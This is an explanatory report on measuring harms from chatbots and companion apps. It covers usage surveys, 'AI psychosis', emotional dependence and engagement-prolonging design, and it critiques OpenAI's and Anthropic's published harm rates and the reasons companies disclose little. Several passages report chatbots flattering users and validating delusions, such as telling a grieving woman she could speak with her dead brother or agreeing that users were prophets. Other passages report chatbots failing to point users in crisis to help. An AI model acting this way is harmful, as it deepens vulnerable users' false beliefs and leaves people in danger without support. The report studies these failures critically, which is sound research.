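# Independent measurement of harms caused by deployed chatbots and companion apps

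## Chatbots, companion apps and what can be measured

A chatbot is a computer program that answers messages in ordinary language. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, chatbots have become everyday consumer products, and people bring them private troubles as well as homework and office tasks. Journalists, relatives and clinicians have linked some of those conversations to delusions, suicide and dependence that users find hard to break. Researchers outside the AI companies are trying to measure how often such harm occurs and determine whether the chatbots cause it. This is difficult because the companies hold the conversations and decide what to release, and because a person who comes to harm may have been lonely or unwell long before opening the app.

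### General assistants and companion apps

Current chatbots run on large language models, which compute the words likely to come next from the text received so far. That text includes the user's earlier messages, so a strange claim made an hour ago is part of the input for the current reply. Developers train the model on large amounts of text from books, websites and other sources, adjust it with further training (often on people's ratings of sample answers), and add written instructions and filters. Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which studies technology for the state legislature, points out in *AI Chatbots* (2026) that even the developer cannot know in advance how a chatbot will answer a given message. Anyone testing a chatbot therefore has to send the same message many times, because a single reply may not be typical.

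General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are built for a wide range of tasks. Companion apps are chatbots built to act as a friend, partner or character; Replika and Character.AI are the best-known examples. A smaller class of chatbots is built for mental-health support, offering breathing exercises or help between therapy sessions, for example. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* of 20 November 2026 that the Food and Drug Administration had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care.

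The categories overlap, since many people confide in a general assistant. JCOTS concluded that separating companion apps from chatbots that people happen to use for companionship is not meaningful for policy, because the risks come from the language model and the design features that both share. That may be right for legislators, but the product type is still worth recording in research, because someone who installs an app to have a virtual partner probably differs from someone who ends up talking about a divorce while drafting a letter, and the two products have very different numbers of users.

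### How many people use them, and for what

*Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February 2026. It found that 49% of adults use chatbots. About a quarter of all adults use them daily, and 4% almost constantly. ChatGPT was used by 44% of adults and Character.AI by a tenth or fewer. Chatbot use falls with age, from 66% of adults under 30 to 23% of those 65 and over. The figures are well above Pew's from 2024, but the size of the rise is uncertain because Pew changed the question. Itused to ask only people who had heard of chatbots whether they had ever used one.

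The best recent source on teenagers' chatbot use is *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 conducted in September and October 2025. In the survey, 64% of teenagers said they use chatbots and 16% said they had used them for casual conversation. Only about half of the parents thought their child used one, so asking parents may understate teenagers' use.

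Far fewer people turn to chatbots for comfort, and estimates of how many depend heavily on who runs the survey, whom they ask and what they ask about. Pew's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* gives separate adult figures for emotional support and for companionship. GAO reported that nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 had used a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025. That matches a survey of 1,009 young people by the research organisation RAND, described in Daily Briefing's *AMA sounds the alarm over youths turning to AI for mental health* (2026). An earlier 2025 survey of the same age group, by researchers from RAND, Harvard and Brown, found about one in eight, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *One in eight adolescents and young adults use AI chatbots* (2025). Open Minds' *Adolescents Are Using Generative AI For Mental Health Advice*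 gives the exact figure.

| Population | Time of survey | Use in question | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | February 2026 | Emotional support or advice | 10% | Pew Research Center |
| US adults | February 2026 | Companionship | 4% | Pew Research Center |
| US teenagers, 13–17 | September–October 2025 | Emotional support or advice | 12% | McClain and colleagues |
| US ages 12–21 | Earlier in 2025 | Mental health advice | 13.1% | Open Minds |
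| US ages 12–21 | November 2025 | Mental health advice | 19.2% | Daily Briefing |

Other estimates are higher. The National Academy of Medicine's *AI Chatbots For Mental Health* reports that 22% of those over 18 have sought mental health advice from a chatbot, about twice Pew's adult figure for emotional support. JCOTS cites the UK's AI Security Institute as finding that around a third of respondents had used chatbots for emotional support within a year. In testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, the psychiatrist Wei (2025) cited surveys suggesting a figure between 25% and 50%. These numbers do not necessarily conflict. "Advice" is a lower bar than "support", the surveys cover different countries, and young adults raise the average. In Pew's February survey, one in five adults under 30 had turned to a chatbot for emotional support or advice. The rise from 13.1% to 19.2%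 could be real growth within a year, or could partly reflect differences between the two surveys.

JCOTS also reports, citing Pew, that 14% of US adults use chatbots for companionship or emotional support. This looks like the sum of Pew's 10% and 4%, which counts twice anyone who does both. The share who do at least one must be between 10% and 14%, and it is closer to 10% if most people who seek companionship also seek support.

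### Four kinds of harm

Chatbot-related delusions are fixed false beliefs that arise or worsen in connection with chatbot use. The suspected mechanism is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with, praise or validate the user whether or not this is warranted. Training on people's ratings encourages sycophancy because people like agreement. A 2026 article, *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*, summarises research in which users preferred and trusted sycophantic replies and became more confident in their own beliefs. GAO notes that no single setting turns the tendency off. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model for being too sycophantic.

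In a delusional spiral, the user's claims and the chatbot's replies build on one another over a long exchange. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) retells the case of a man who opened ChatGPT for his son's school assignment and over three weeks became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking mathematical formula. He had no previous psychiatric diagnosis, but he stopped sleeping and eating properly and grew paranoid.

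A chatbot can also fail in a single reply, when a user mentions suicide, self-harm or some other acute danger. It may miss the signs, supply dangerous information or leave out any route to human help, and each of these faults needs its own score. In October 2026, *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reported research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently did not refer users to resources. A year earlier, Common Sense Media (2025), a research and advocacy organisation concerned with young people and technology, had worked with a Stanford laboratory and found that responses to suicidal thoughts had improved significantly. The same products kept missing the warning signs of conditions such as eating disorders, mania and psychosis, which a test covering only explicit talk of suicide would not have detected.

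Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs in a way that displaces other people or is hard to stop. OpenAI calls its own, similar category "emotional reliance". Hours of use are not enough to identify it. Someone housebound may talk to Replika every evening without seeing other people any less, while a lighter user may have stopped seeing a friend.

The fourth category is design that prolongs use. Engagement optimization is training or designing a product to raise time spent, return visits or user approval. The features that JCOTS associates with emotional risk include human-like design, techniques that prolong a conversation and weak ways of ending one. Such design is a property of the product rather than an injury, but it belongs with the harms because it may contribute to the other three and because researchers can examine it without finding an injured user. Sycophancy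 fits both this category and the injuries to users, since it can keep a healthy user coming back and can also reinforce a delusion.

### Where "AI psychosis" came from

The hypothesis that chatbots might generate delusions in people prone to psychosis is older than the press reports. The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard raised it in a November 2023 editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin*. Østergaard returned to it in August 2025 in a second editorial, subtitled "From Guesswork to Emerging Cases". Chatbot users, their relatives and journalists had been writing in, mostly with anecdotes, and Østergaard called for systematic research. By then newspapers were running similar stories under the label "AI psychosis".

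Olisaeloka and colleagues use the label provisionally and say that it does not match any existing diagnostic category. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, hallucinations and disordered thinking, but they observe that accounts of chatbot cases feature delusions far more often than the other two. The 2026 review *Characterizing the spiral* notes that most of the reported cases include no structured psychiatric assessment and no follow-up, so it is often unclear whether a person had a first psychotic episode, a flare-up of an illness nobody had noticed, or odd beliefs that fall short of illness. No reported case has established that a chatbot caused the delusion.

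The commentary *AI psychosis is not a new threat* notes that patients in earlier decades believed the radio or television was sending them messages, and that later patients believed this of websites. Because delusions take up whatever technology is around, a delusion about a chatbot is weak evidence that the chatbot helped produce it. The commentary acknowledges one difference, that a chatbot replies fluently and seems to address the person. The chatbot's role is therefore uncertain, so the definition above uses the wording "arise or worsen in connection with", which leaves the cause open.

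### What users say they get from it

Users also report benefits, which have to be weighed against the harms. According to Open Minds, the earlier 2025 survey of people aged 12 to 21 found that 92.7% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice called it somewhat or very helpful. The American Psychological Association, in its *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025), attributes the demand partly to growing loneliness, a shortage of providers and gaps in health insurance. Chatbots are cheap and easy to reach. For some users the realistic alternative is no help at all, and a fair comparison has to include that possibility.

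Satisfaction ratings are hard to interpret, though, because if users prefer sycophantic replies, we would expect them to rate both helpful and flattering chatbots highly. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, a review of press coverage, likewise describes how round-the-clock availability, lack of judgement and human-like empathy attract people to these products and may also make some users more vulnerable. Adults in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues most often said that chatbots neither help nor hurt their happiness or their relationships.

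### What the chatbot says, how the user is, what happens later

A study can measure what the chatbot says by calculating the rate of good or bad replies in real chat logs (the stored text of users' conversations) or in test conversations. *Teens Should Steer Clear of Using AI Chatbots for Mental Health* (Klein, 2025) describes one such study, in which Common Sense Media's testers spent four months on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. Tests like these are comparatively cheap and put no patient at risk. However, their results go out of date quickly because companies replace their models every few months, and they don't measure how replies affect users, who may ignore even a dreadful answer.

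Researchers can also measure the user's state, such as whether they are lonely, dependent, deluded or suicidal. This requires a questionnaire or a clinical interview. Researchers sometimes infer the state from the user's messages instead, but this is weaker evidence because someone drafting a novel about a prophet can write much the same sentences as someone who believes they are a prophet.

Later outcomes for the user, such as going to hospital, losing a job, leaving a marriage or recovering, matter most and are the hardest to measure. Measuring them requires following identified people for months or years. Greene-Sanders (2026), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, writes that much of what is known about people's interactions with chatbots comes from short-term studies or company disclosures, and suggests that Congress consider funding long-term studies.

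Olisaeloka and colleagues summarise a case that combines these kinds of evidence. A 26-year-old woman with no history of psychotic illness came to believe, during long chatbot sessions, that she could communicate with her dead brother. In her chat log, the chatbot encouraged the belief and reassured her that she was not crazy. Her clinicians recorded agitation, racing ideas and pressured speech. Most reported cases do not include evidence of both the chatbot's replies and the user's state. The woman had also been sleeping badly and taking a prescribed stimulant, and either might have contributed.

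*Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 39% of US adults think chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness, 19% think they do more to help, and 27% are unsure. These figures measure beliefs about other people rather than harm itself. Half the sample do not use chatbots, and the beliefs may largely reflect the news.

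### Denominators and comparison groups

JCOTS notes that the *New York Times* documented more than 50 psychological crises associated with chatbot use within about a year. This count shows that such crises occur, but estimating the risk to a user would also require the number of people who used chatbots in that period.

The risk implied by a count of cases depends on how many people use the app. Suppose that in one year hospitals admit 60 people with delusions who use a particular companion app. If the app has 20 million users, the rate is 0.3 admissions per 100,000 users. If it has 200,000, the rate is 30 per 100,000. Rates per user, per conversation and per week can also differ greatly even when all are correct. OpenAI's published rates count users in a given week, and multiplying them by 52 would not give a yearly rate, because the same person may be counted in many weeks.

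Suppose the app has 200,000 users, and 30 per 100,000 of them go to hospital with delusions in a year. Whether that rate is high depends on how often people who do not use the app do the same. Suppose researchers find a million non-users of the same ages, of whom 150 were in hospital with delusions that year, or 15 per 100,000. The app seems to double the risk. Then someone splits both groups by whether people already had a psychiatric history.

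| Group (all figures invented) | People | Admissions | Per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with a psychiatric history | 40,000 | 44 | 110 |
| Users without one | 160,000 | 16 | 10 |
| All users | 200,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Non-users with a psychiatric history | 50,000 | 55 | 110 |
| Non-users without one | 950,000 | 95 | 10 |
| All non-users | 1,000,000 | 150 | 15 |

When users are compared with non-users who had the same prior risk, the rates are identical. The app in this example attracts people who were already at risk, who make up a fifth of its users and a twentieth of everyone else, but it doesn't change anyone's risk. The bias can also run the other way, and a harmful product that appeals mainly to healthy people will look safe.

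Splitting people by medical history corrects only for conditions that were recorded. Olisaeloka and colleagues think it plausible that unrecognised symptoms drive some people into heavy chatbot use, which then makes the symptoms worse. In that case, neither the chatbot nor the illness is the sole cause. Assigning people to the app at random would remove the bias that arises when people choose whether to use it. But at a rate of 30 admissions per 100,000 people a year, we would expect only 0.3 admissions in a trial that gave the app to 1,000 people for a year, and running such a trial would also raise ethical concerns. Trials can realistically look for more common and milder effects, such as a change in loneliness or in confidence in a false belief, but they would leave open whether those effects lead to the rare, severe harms.

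### Degrees of independence

Who ran a study matters as well as how it was run. At one end of the range are studies with no company involvement, such as Pew's surveys of the public or tests in which a group opens an account and chats with the product. No company can shape the questions or suppress the results, but the researchers see only what an ordinary user sees or what users choose to share. The researchers may also have commitments of their own, as advocacy organisations do, and an independent test can still be badly done.

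Some studies fall in the middle because university researchers or other outside authors work with company data, sometimes alongside company staff. The data can be far better than anything an outsider could collect. For example, one OpenAI study that Wei cites drew on ChatGPT conversations from November 2022 to July 2025. The useful questions about control are who chose the sample, who decided what would count as harm, and whether the company could have stopped publication. Having an outside author on the paper doesn't settle any of these, and other researchers can't check the result if they aren't allowed to see the data.

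The least independent evidence is a company's study of its own product, which the company designs, runs and chooses whether to publish. According to GAO, several makers of mental-health chatbots report randomised trials of their products. Such studies can be careful, and for some questions they are the only evidence available. But they are also the studies whose disappointing results are easiest to withhold, and JCOTS found that commercial chatbots lack independent, verifiable safety testing against which to check what companies publish.

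## What developers publish about harm to users, and why it is so little

OpenAI and Anthropic have both searched their users' conversations for signs of harm and published how often they found them. Nobody outside the companies can check these figures. When a condition is rare, even a small error in the method can change the result a lot.

### OpenAI's weekly rates

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI announced an update to ChatGPT's default model and published three estimates of how many users show signs of serious trouble. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these estimates as shares of the users active in a given week and shares of all messages.

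| Possible signs of | Weekly users | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

One person can show several kinds of signs, so adding up the rates would count some people more than once. The share of users given for suicide counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes hints and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

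OpenAI's staff first wrote "taxonomies", detailed guides to the signs of each problem and to good and bad replies. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and a detection system flagged conversations that seemed to match them. OpenAI does not give the size of the sample, the dates it covers or the system's error rates, and it warns that the estimates may change substantially. The estimates also include anyone who was already ill before using ChatGPT.

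OpenAI's announcement mainly reported improvements. The company estimated that the update cut the number of replies that fell short of its own standard by 65% in conversations about psychosis, mania or suicide, and by about 80% in conversations about emotional reliance. It did not publish the starting rates, so a 65% cut could be a fall from 10% of replies to 3.5%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

OpenAI also compared the August and October versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations for each of three problems. The share of acceptable replies rose from 27% to 92% for psychosis and mania, from 77% to 91% for suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% for emotional reliance. In an addendum to GPT-5's system card (the safety report that a developer publishes with a model), OpenAI says it built the new tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. That makes the tests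 sensitive, but it can also exaggerate the new model's improvement. Because replies vary, even the same model will usually do somewhat better when retested on conversations it failed.

Clinicians found a smaller improvement, though against a different baseline. They rated more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the new model than from the older GPT-4o. Any two clinicians agreed on 71% to 77% of replies. Whether that is good depends on the share of replies that were undesirable, which OpenAI does not report. If half were undesirable, two raters guessing at random would agree half the time. If a fifth were undesirable and both raters guessed "undesirable" that often, they would agree 68% of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²), and 71% would be barely better than guessing.

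### From a rate to a number of people

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million in February 2026. It did not update the October rates. If those rates still held, about 630,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 1.35 million showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

These numbers assume that the detection system makes no mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the users who show no signs of psychosis or mania, which would be an excellent result for most medical tests, it would flag about 900,000 people a week even if none of ChatGPT's users were ill. That is more than the 630,000 implied by OpenAI's rate. If 0.07% is the share of users the system flagged, its false-positive rate must be below 0.07%, and the share of flagged users who really show these signs depends on how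 far below.

Let *p* be the share of users who really show the signs, *s* the share of those users whom the system catches, and *f* the share of all other users whom it flags by mistake. The share it flags is then

flagged = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

and solving for the true share gives

*p* = (flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*).

With the flagged share fixed at 0.07%, different error rates lead to very different conclusions.

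| False-positive rate (*f*) | Share of real cases caught (*s*) | True share (*p*) | People, of 900 million | Flagged users who are real cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.14% | 1,260,000 | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 0.07% | 630,000 | 100% |
| 0.03% | 80% | 0.05% | 450,000 | 57% |
| 0.06% | 80% | 0.0125% | 113,000 | 14% |
| 0.07% | any | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The true rate could therefore be twice the 0.07% that OpenAI published, or zero. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false alarms to catch a useful share of the real cases, and compares this to a test for a rare disease that flags more healthy people than sick ones. It does not say whether it corrected the 0.07% for these errors.

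False positives can distort the rate per user more than the rate per message. If a system misjudged one harmless message in 100,000, those errors would make up only a tenth of the 0.01% of messages that OpenAI reports. But if one flagged message is enough to count a user, and the errors are independent, someone who sends 100 harmless messages a week has a 0.1% chance of being counted by mistake that week, and someone who sends 1,000 has a 1% chance. Heavy users would then look more disturbed than light users even if the two groups were equally well.

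To settle how many people the 0.07% represents, OpenAI would have to disclose:

- whether the figure is a raw count or a corrected estimate;
- the definition, and whether one message is enough to count a user;
- how many users and messages it examined, from which dates, countries and languages, with a margin of error;
- the share of flagged users whom clinicians confirm as showing the signs;
- the share of real cases that the system misses;
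- how many of the same people it flags from week to week;
- the same measurement for earlier months and earlier models.

Outsiders would learn the most from the fourth item, for the least work. If clinicians read the conversations of 1,000 randomly chosen flagged users and confirmed 600, the confirmed rate would be 0.042% of users, or about 378,000 people. Missed cases are much harder to count. If clinicians read the conversations of 10,000 unflagged users and found no signs of psychosis or mania, they still couldn't rule out, with 95% confidence, that 0.03% of unflagged users show such signs, which would be another 270,000 people.

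Critics asked for several of these items within days. Three former officials of US consumer-protection agencies, writing for Georgetown Law (2025), objected that OpenAI had not described its method in detail, promised regular updates or explained why it left out problems such as substance abuse. Steven Adler, who once led product safety at OpenAI, argued in a *New York Times* essay, reprinted by DT Next as *Moral hazard*, that nobody can tell whether things have improved without figures from earlier periods. Adler wants regular reports, perhaps quarterly, like those YouTube, Meta and Reddit publish on other safety matters.

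### OpenAI's earlier study with MIT

OpenAI had already searched ChatGPT conversations for emotional content in a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, which also included a randomised trial. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes 25 classifiers. Each was a language model given a written question, such as whether the chatbot had called the user by a pet name. Five broad classifiers tested for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem issues and dependence. The other 20 were narrower and ran only where a related broad classifier had found something. OpenAI applied the classifiers to more than 3 million conversations without anyone reading the text.

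The study can't give a rate for all ChatGPT users because OpenAI deliberately selected heavy users. These "power users" had ranked, on at least one day, among the top 1,000 users by number of messages in Advanced Voice Mode, ChatGPT's spoken version. OpenAI compared them with a random sample of other voice users.

The most useful finding in OpenAI's study is that emotional use is spread very unevenly. OpenAI studied about 6,000 power users who wrote or spoke mostly in English. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered the classifier rarely or never, while a small number triggered it in more than half of their conversations. An average over all users would hide this small group, so a study of dependence should report the whole distribution, or at least the top tenth. Over time, most of the power users showed flat or falling levels of emotional content and a few showed rising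 levels, but OpenAI knew too little about their lives to say whether the chatbot was responsible.

Some evidence supports the classifiers. In a survey with 4,076 responses, OpenAI asked users whether they considered ChatGPT a friend. Among the roughly 400 people with both answers and suitable conversations, those who agreed triggered the classifiers more often. This is a modest check, since people chose whether to answer and the survey appeared only on the website, while voice mode was first available on phones. But Phang and colleagues published the classifiers' instructions, so other researchers can run them on conversations they obtain and test them against human readers. OpenAI has not done the same for the system behind the October rates.

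### Anthropic's two studies

Anthropic's 2025 study of affective use classified 2.9% of conversations with its chatbot Claude as emotional. This figure measures use rather than harm, because it includes conversations in which people got the advice they wanted about a break-up.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a second study, comes closer to measuring harm. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic. It examined 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for what it calls disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could give the user false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that ought to reflect the user's values. A small model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, then acted as an LLM judge (a language model that labels messages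 in place of human readers) and rated the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

Claude received a severe rating for distorting reality in 0.076% of conversations. This category covers replies that confirm a delusion or supply invented information, though outright invention was rare. In some conversations, Claude emphatically agreed with users that they were under surveillance or were prophets. In 0.048% of all conversations, the user showed signs of having adopted a distorted belief. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis.

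Anthropic's 0.076% is close to OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted users whose messages showed signs of illness, while Anthropic counted conversations in which the chatbot's replies could mislead the user.

Anthropic's overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. A companion app whose replies were no worse than Claude's would still have a much higher overall rate, because few people use companion apps for software development. Researchers should therefore compare products topic by topic.

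Sharma and colleagues report more about their errors than OpenAI does about its own. More than 95% of their judge's ratings fell within one level of a human's, but this is an easy standard on a four-level scale. A judge that called every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The figure is therefore little help in estimating how often a "severe" label is correct, and the severe cases are the ones that matter here. The first filter also misses about a tenth of the relevant conversations. Because privacy rules limited the analysis to single conversations, it would miss a delusional spiral that built up over many sessions, each of which looked fairly harmless.

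### Test scores in later releases

Since October 2025, OpenAI has mostly reported test scores. With GPT-5.1, it added tests for mental health and emotional reliance to its pre-release safety review. The mental health tests cover replies to users who may be delusional, psychotic or manic, and the emotional reliance tests cover replies that encourage unhealthy attachment.

The system card for GPT-Live, a newer family of voice models, gives the main model scores of 0.84 for mental health and 0.91 for emotional reliance on prompts that OpenAI wrote to provoke failures. The older Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.57 and 0.72. OpenAI cautions that the results are not a guide to performance in ordinary use, so a score of 0.84 does not mean that 16% of distressed users get a bad reply. Such scores can show that one model handles difficult prompts better than another, but they don't measure how many people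 are in difficulty. Comparing them across several years of system cards is also risky because OpenAI expects the tests to change.

A later post describes safety summaries, which are meant to help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time. OpenAI again relied on internal testing. The feature so far covers only self-harm and harm to others, not delusions or dependence.

### How little research the companies publish

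The rates above cover two developers and leave out Google, which claims more than 750 million users for Gemini (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). That is almost as many users as ChatGPT has.

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 9,439 papers on generative AI, published from January 2020 to March 2025 by five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words associated with particular risks, and credited each company with a fraction of a paper equal to its share of the authors. About 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk uses and effects, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. Six dealt with effects on behaviour, and none with addiction or with relationships between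 users and chatbots.

The search did not include xAI or Character.AI, and it probably missed some of Meta's work. Its keywords for behaviour included "sycophancy" and "addictive" but not "loneliness" or "companion". It ended before OpenAI's October post and Anthropic's disempowerment study. Because it counted published papers, it can't show whether a company never studied a problem or studied it and didn't publish the result.

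Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, but their numbers only partly support this. University researchers have no chatbot to sell, yet only 16 of their 3,578 papers were on behaviour, compared with six of the companies' 1,527, or about 0.4% in both cases. Something else must be holding the universities back, most likely a lack of data. The figures for accuracy, which includes invented facts and coding errors, fit the commercial explanation better. Companies devoted 1.6% of their papers to it and universities 0.8%. Errors of that kind make a product harder to sell, so companies do seem to publish research on failures when fixing them is good for business.

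### Why so little comes out

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand the other's internal documents, a process called discovery. A company that investigates whether its chatbot harms people is therefore creating evidence that a jury may see. The Markup (2026) reported that two California lawsuits against the owners of Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snap were already exposing embarrassing internal conversations and findings, especially at Meta. Levy (2026) reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* that Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle claims over children's safety. OpenAI now faces lawsuits too, and in early 2026 a California court combined a number of mental health cases against it into a single proceeding.

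Companies also take a legal risk by not publishing what they know. When eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, they accused it of failing to disclose known risks adequately, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI responded by pointing to its parental controls, break reminders and protections for younger users. Plaintiffs can also obtain unpublished documents through discovery, so fear of lawsuits better explains why a company would not investigate at all than why it would withhold a finding. That fear also did not stop OpenAI from publishing its October figures while a family was suing over their son's suicide. Strauss and colleagues think companies would share more if the law protected them for doing so, as it protects American banks that report suspicious transactions in good faith.

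Bad publicity can hurt a company even without a lawsuit. In *We Need a New Kind of Research for the AI Generation*, Masiello (2025) writes that social media companies have few incentives to give data to researchers who may criticise their products, and that Meta disabled researchers' access rather than allow independent data collection. Masiello makes this criticism even though their consulting firm works for several chatbot companies. Concern for reputation can also lead companies to publish good news. OpenAI released its rates in the same post as its improvements. If companies generally wait until they have a fix to announce, the public will learn how large a problem was only after the worst has passed, and will never hear about problems that weren't fixed.

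Companies also publish little because they want to grow. Mills Rodrigo argues that they have a financial incentive to keep people on their platforms as long as possible, and that it will get stronger as they try to become profitable. Safety and popularity can conflict. In Anthropic's data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. A company that reports such a problem invites pressure to remove something its users like. But Anthropic published this finding about its own product, so commercial interest doesn't always prevent disclosure. Companies may also have nothing to report because they haven't tested for a problem. According to Adler, OpenAI admitted that it had not tested the sycophantic GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025 for sycophancy, although a test would have cost less than $10 in computing.

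Companies can also cite users' privacy as a reason to publish little, and this is a legitimate concern. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two ChatGPT users who allege that outside contractors read conversations without users' consent. People also tell chatbots about their partners, bosses and parents, and in Anthropic's study the most common subject of distorted beliefs was what another person thought or felt. Masiello is therefore too optimistic in thinking that chatbots raise fewer privacy problems than social media because a conversation involves only one person.

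Privacy is a reason to withhold conversations but not totals. Reporting that 0.07% of users show certain signs identifies nobody, and neither would publishing the flagging system's error rate. Privacy does make the error rate harder to measure, because somebody has to read flagged conversations to count the real cases. Companies could ask users for permission, as Anthropic says it does before anyone views their data, although people who agree may differ from people who refuse.

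Another reason, judging by OpenAI's own caveats, is that the methods are immature. OpenAI's clinicians often disagreed, and the company warns that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A company might reasonably hold back a number that could be wrong by a factor of five, but it would be better to publish the number with its uncertainty. Sharma and colleagues give margins of error for their main rates and have released their instructions to the judge, so readers can discount the results accordingly. Immature methods can't explain why OpenAI published a rate but left out the sample size, which it must know.

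Finally, the first company to publish may get bad press that a competitor with a worse product avoids by publishing nothing. A company that searches harder for harm will also find more cases, so a careful developer can look more dangerous than a careless one. The Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns on the social effects of technology, says some companies might be reluctant to share data if their competitors don't. There is little direct evidence that any company has been punished for publishing first. OpenAI has faced many lawsuits, but that may be because it has the most popular chatbot. If publishing first does put a company at a disadvantage, requiring every large developer to report the same figures on the same dates would remove that disadvantage, though it would do much less to reduce the fear of lawsuits.

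These explanations are hard to tell apart from outside because most of them would lead companies to publish little, but they suggest different remedies. Legal protection would help if companies fear having to hand over their findings in lawsuits, and common reporting rules would help if they fear being the first to publish. Neither would do much if a company prefers not to look for harm.

### Working with a company's data or money

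Companies have the best data on harm to users but the least reason to publish what it shows, so much of the work falls to outsiders. Some outsiders work with a company. The joint project between OpenAI and MIT covered 3 million ChatGPT conversations, which no university could have searched alone. It also included a trial, which an ethics board approved. The researchers registered their questions publicly before running the trial, which makes it harder to drop an unwelcome result. The registration didn't cover the analysis of ordinary conversations. OpenAI selected the users and ran the classifiers for that analysis, and outsiders can't repeat it.

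According to the Center for Humane Technology, research partnerships with developers are one-off and time-limited, and researchers need inside contacts even to ask for one. They must then trust that the company has handed over all the data, including data that makes it look bad. Strauss and colleagues add that academic partnerships typically have tight restrictions and require the company's approval before publication. A conflict of interest that is harder to see than a formal veto arises when researchers hope to get access again next year, and so choose a safer question, soften a summary or leave a bad result for a later paper that never appears.

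Research grants from AI companies can have the same effect even without conditions, because a researcher who depends on renewal has a reason not to offend the funder. Careers also tie researchers to these companies. Strauss and colleagues found surprisingly few papers coauthored by company and university researchers, but they note that people constantly move between the two sectors. A doctoral student who measures harm from ChatGPT today may apply to OpenAI next year, which no funding statement will disclose.

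Paid expert advice raises similar questions. OpenAI says that more than 170 clinicians helped with its work on sensitive conversations by writing ideal answers, rating replies or giving advice. The former officials writing for Georgetown Law ask how independent these clinicians are, whether they can change a decision that would cost the company money, and whether the public will see their assessments.

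Critics of the companies have interests too. The Center for Humane Technology advised the lawyers for the family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide after months of using ChatGPT. It is also building its own programme to measure the effects of AI on people. It discloses both facts, but they are still relevant when judging its claims about OpenAI, just as Masiello's clients are relevant when judging Masiello's recommendation to work with industry.

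A researcher who accepts a company's data can reduce the problem by settling the terms before seeing any results. The contract should give the researcher the final decision on publication and let the company check a draft only for private information and factual errors. The researcher should choose the sample, or at least get a full account of how the company drew it, and should register the analysis in advance. The company should agree to keep the data so another team can repeat the work. If the company refuses, the study may still be worth doing, but the paper should state what it refused.

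## The data outsiders lack and how they obtain some of it

Chatbot companies hold the records that would show how common a problem is, who develops it and whether the chatbot contributed. Outsiders work mostly with conversations that users give them or that lawyers submit in court, and each source leaves out different people.

### What only the company holds

| What the company holds | Question it would answer |
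|---|---|
| Records of the full user population | How common is a problem, and in which groups? |
| One person's sessions, linked over months | Did the problem start before the heavy use, and does it grow or fade? |
| Model version and system prompt | Did replies change when the company changed the product? |
| Memory contents | What did the chatbot carry over from earlier sessions? |
| Assignment to product tests | Did users who got one version do worse than similar users who got another? |
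| Retention figures | Did a harmful feature also bring people back more often? |
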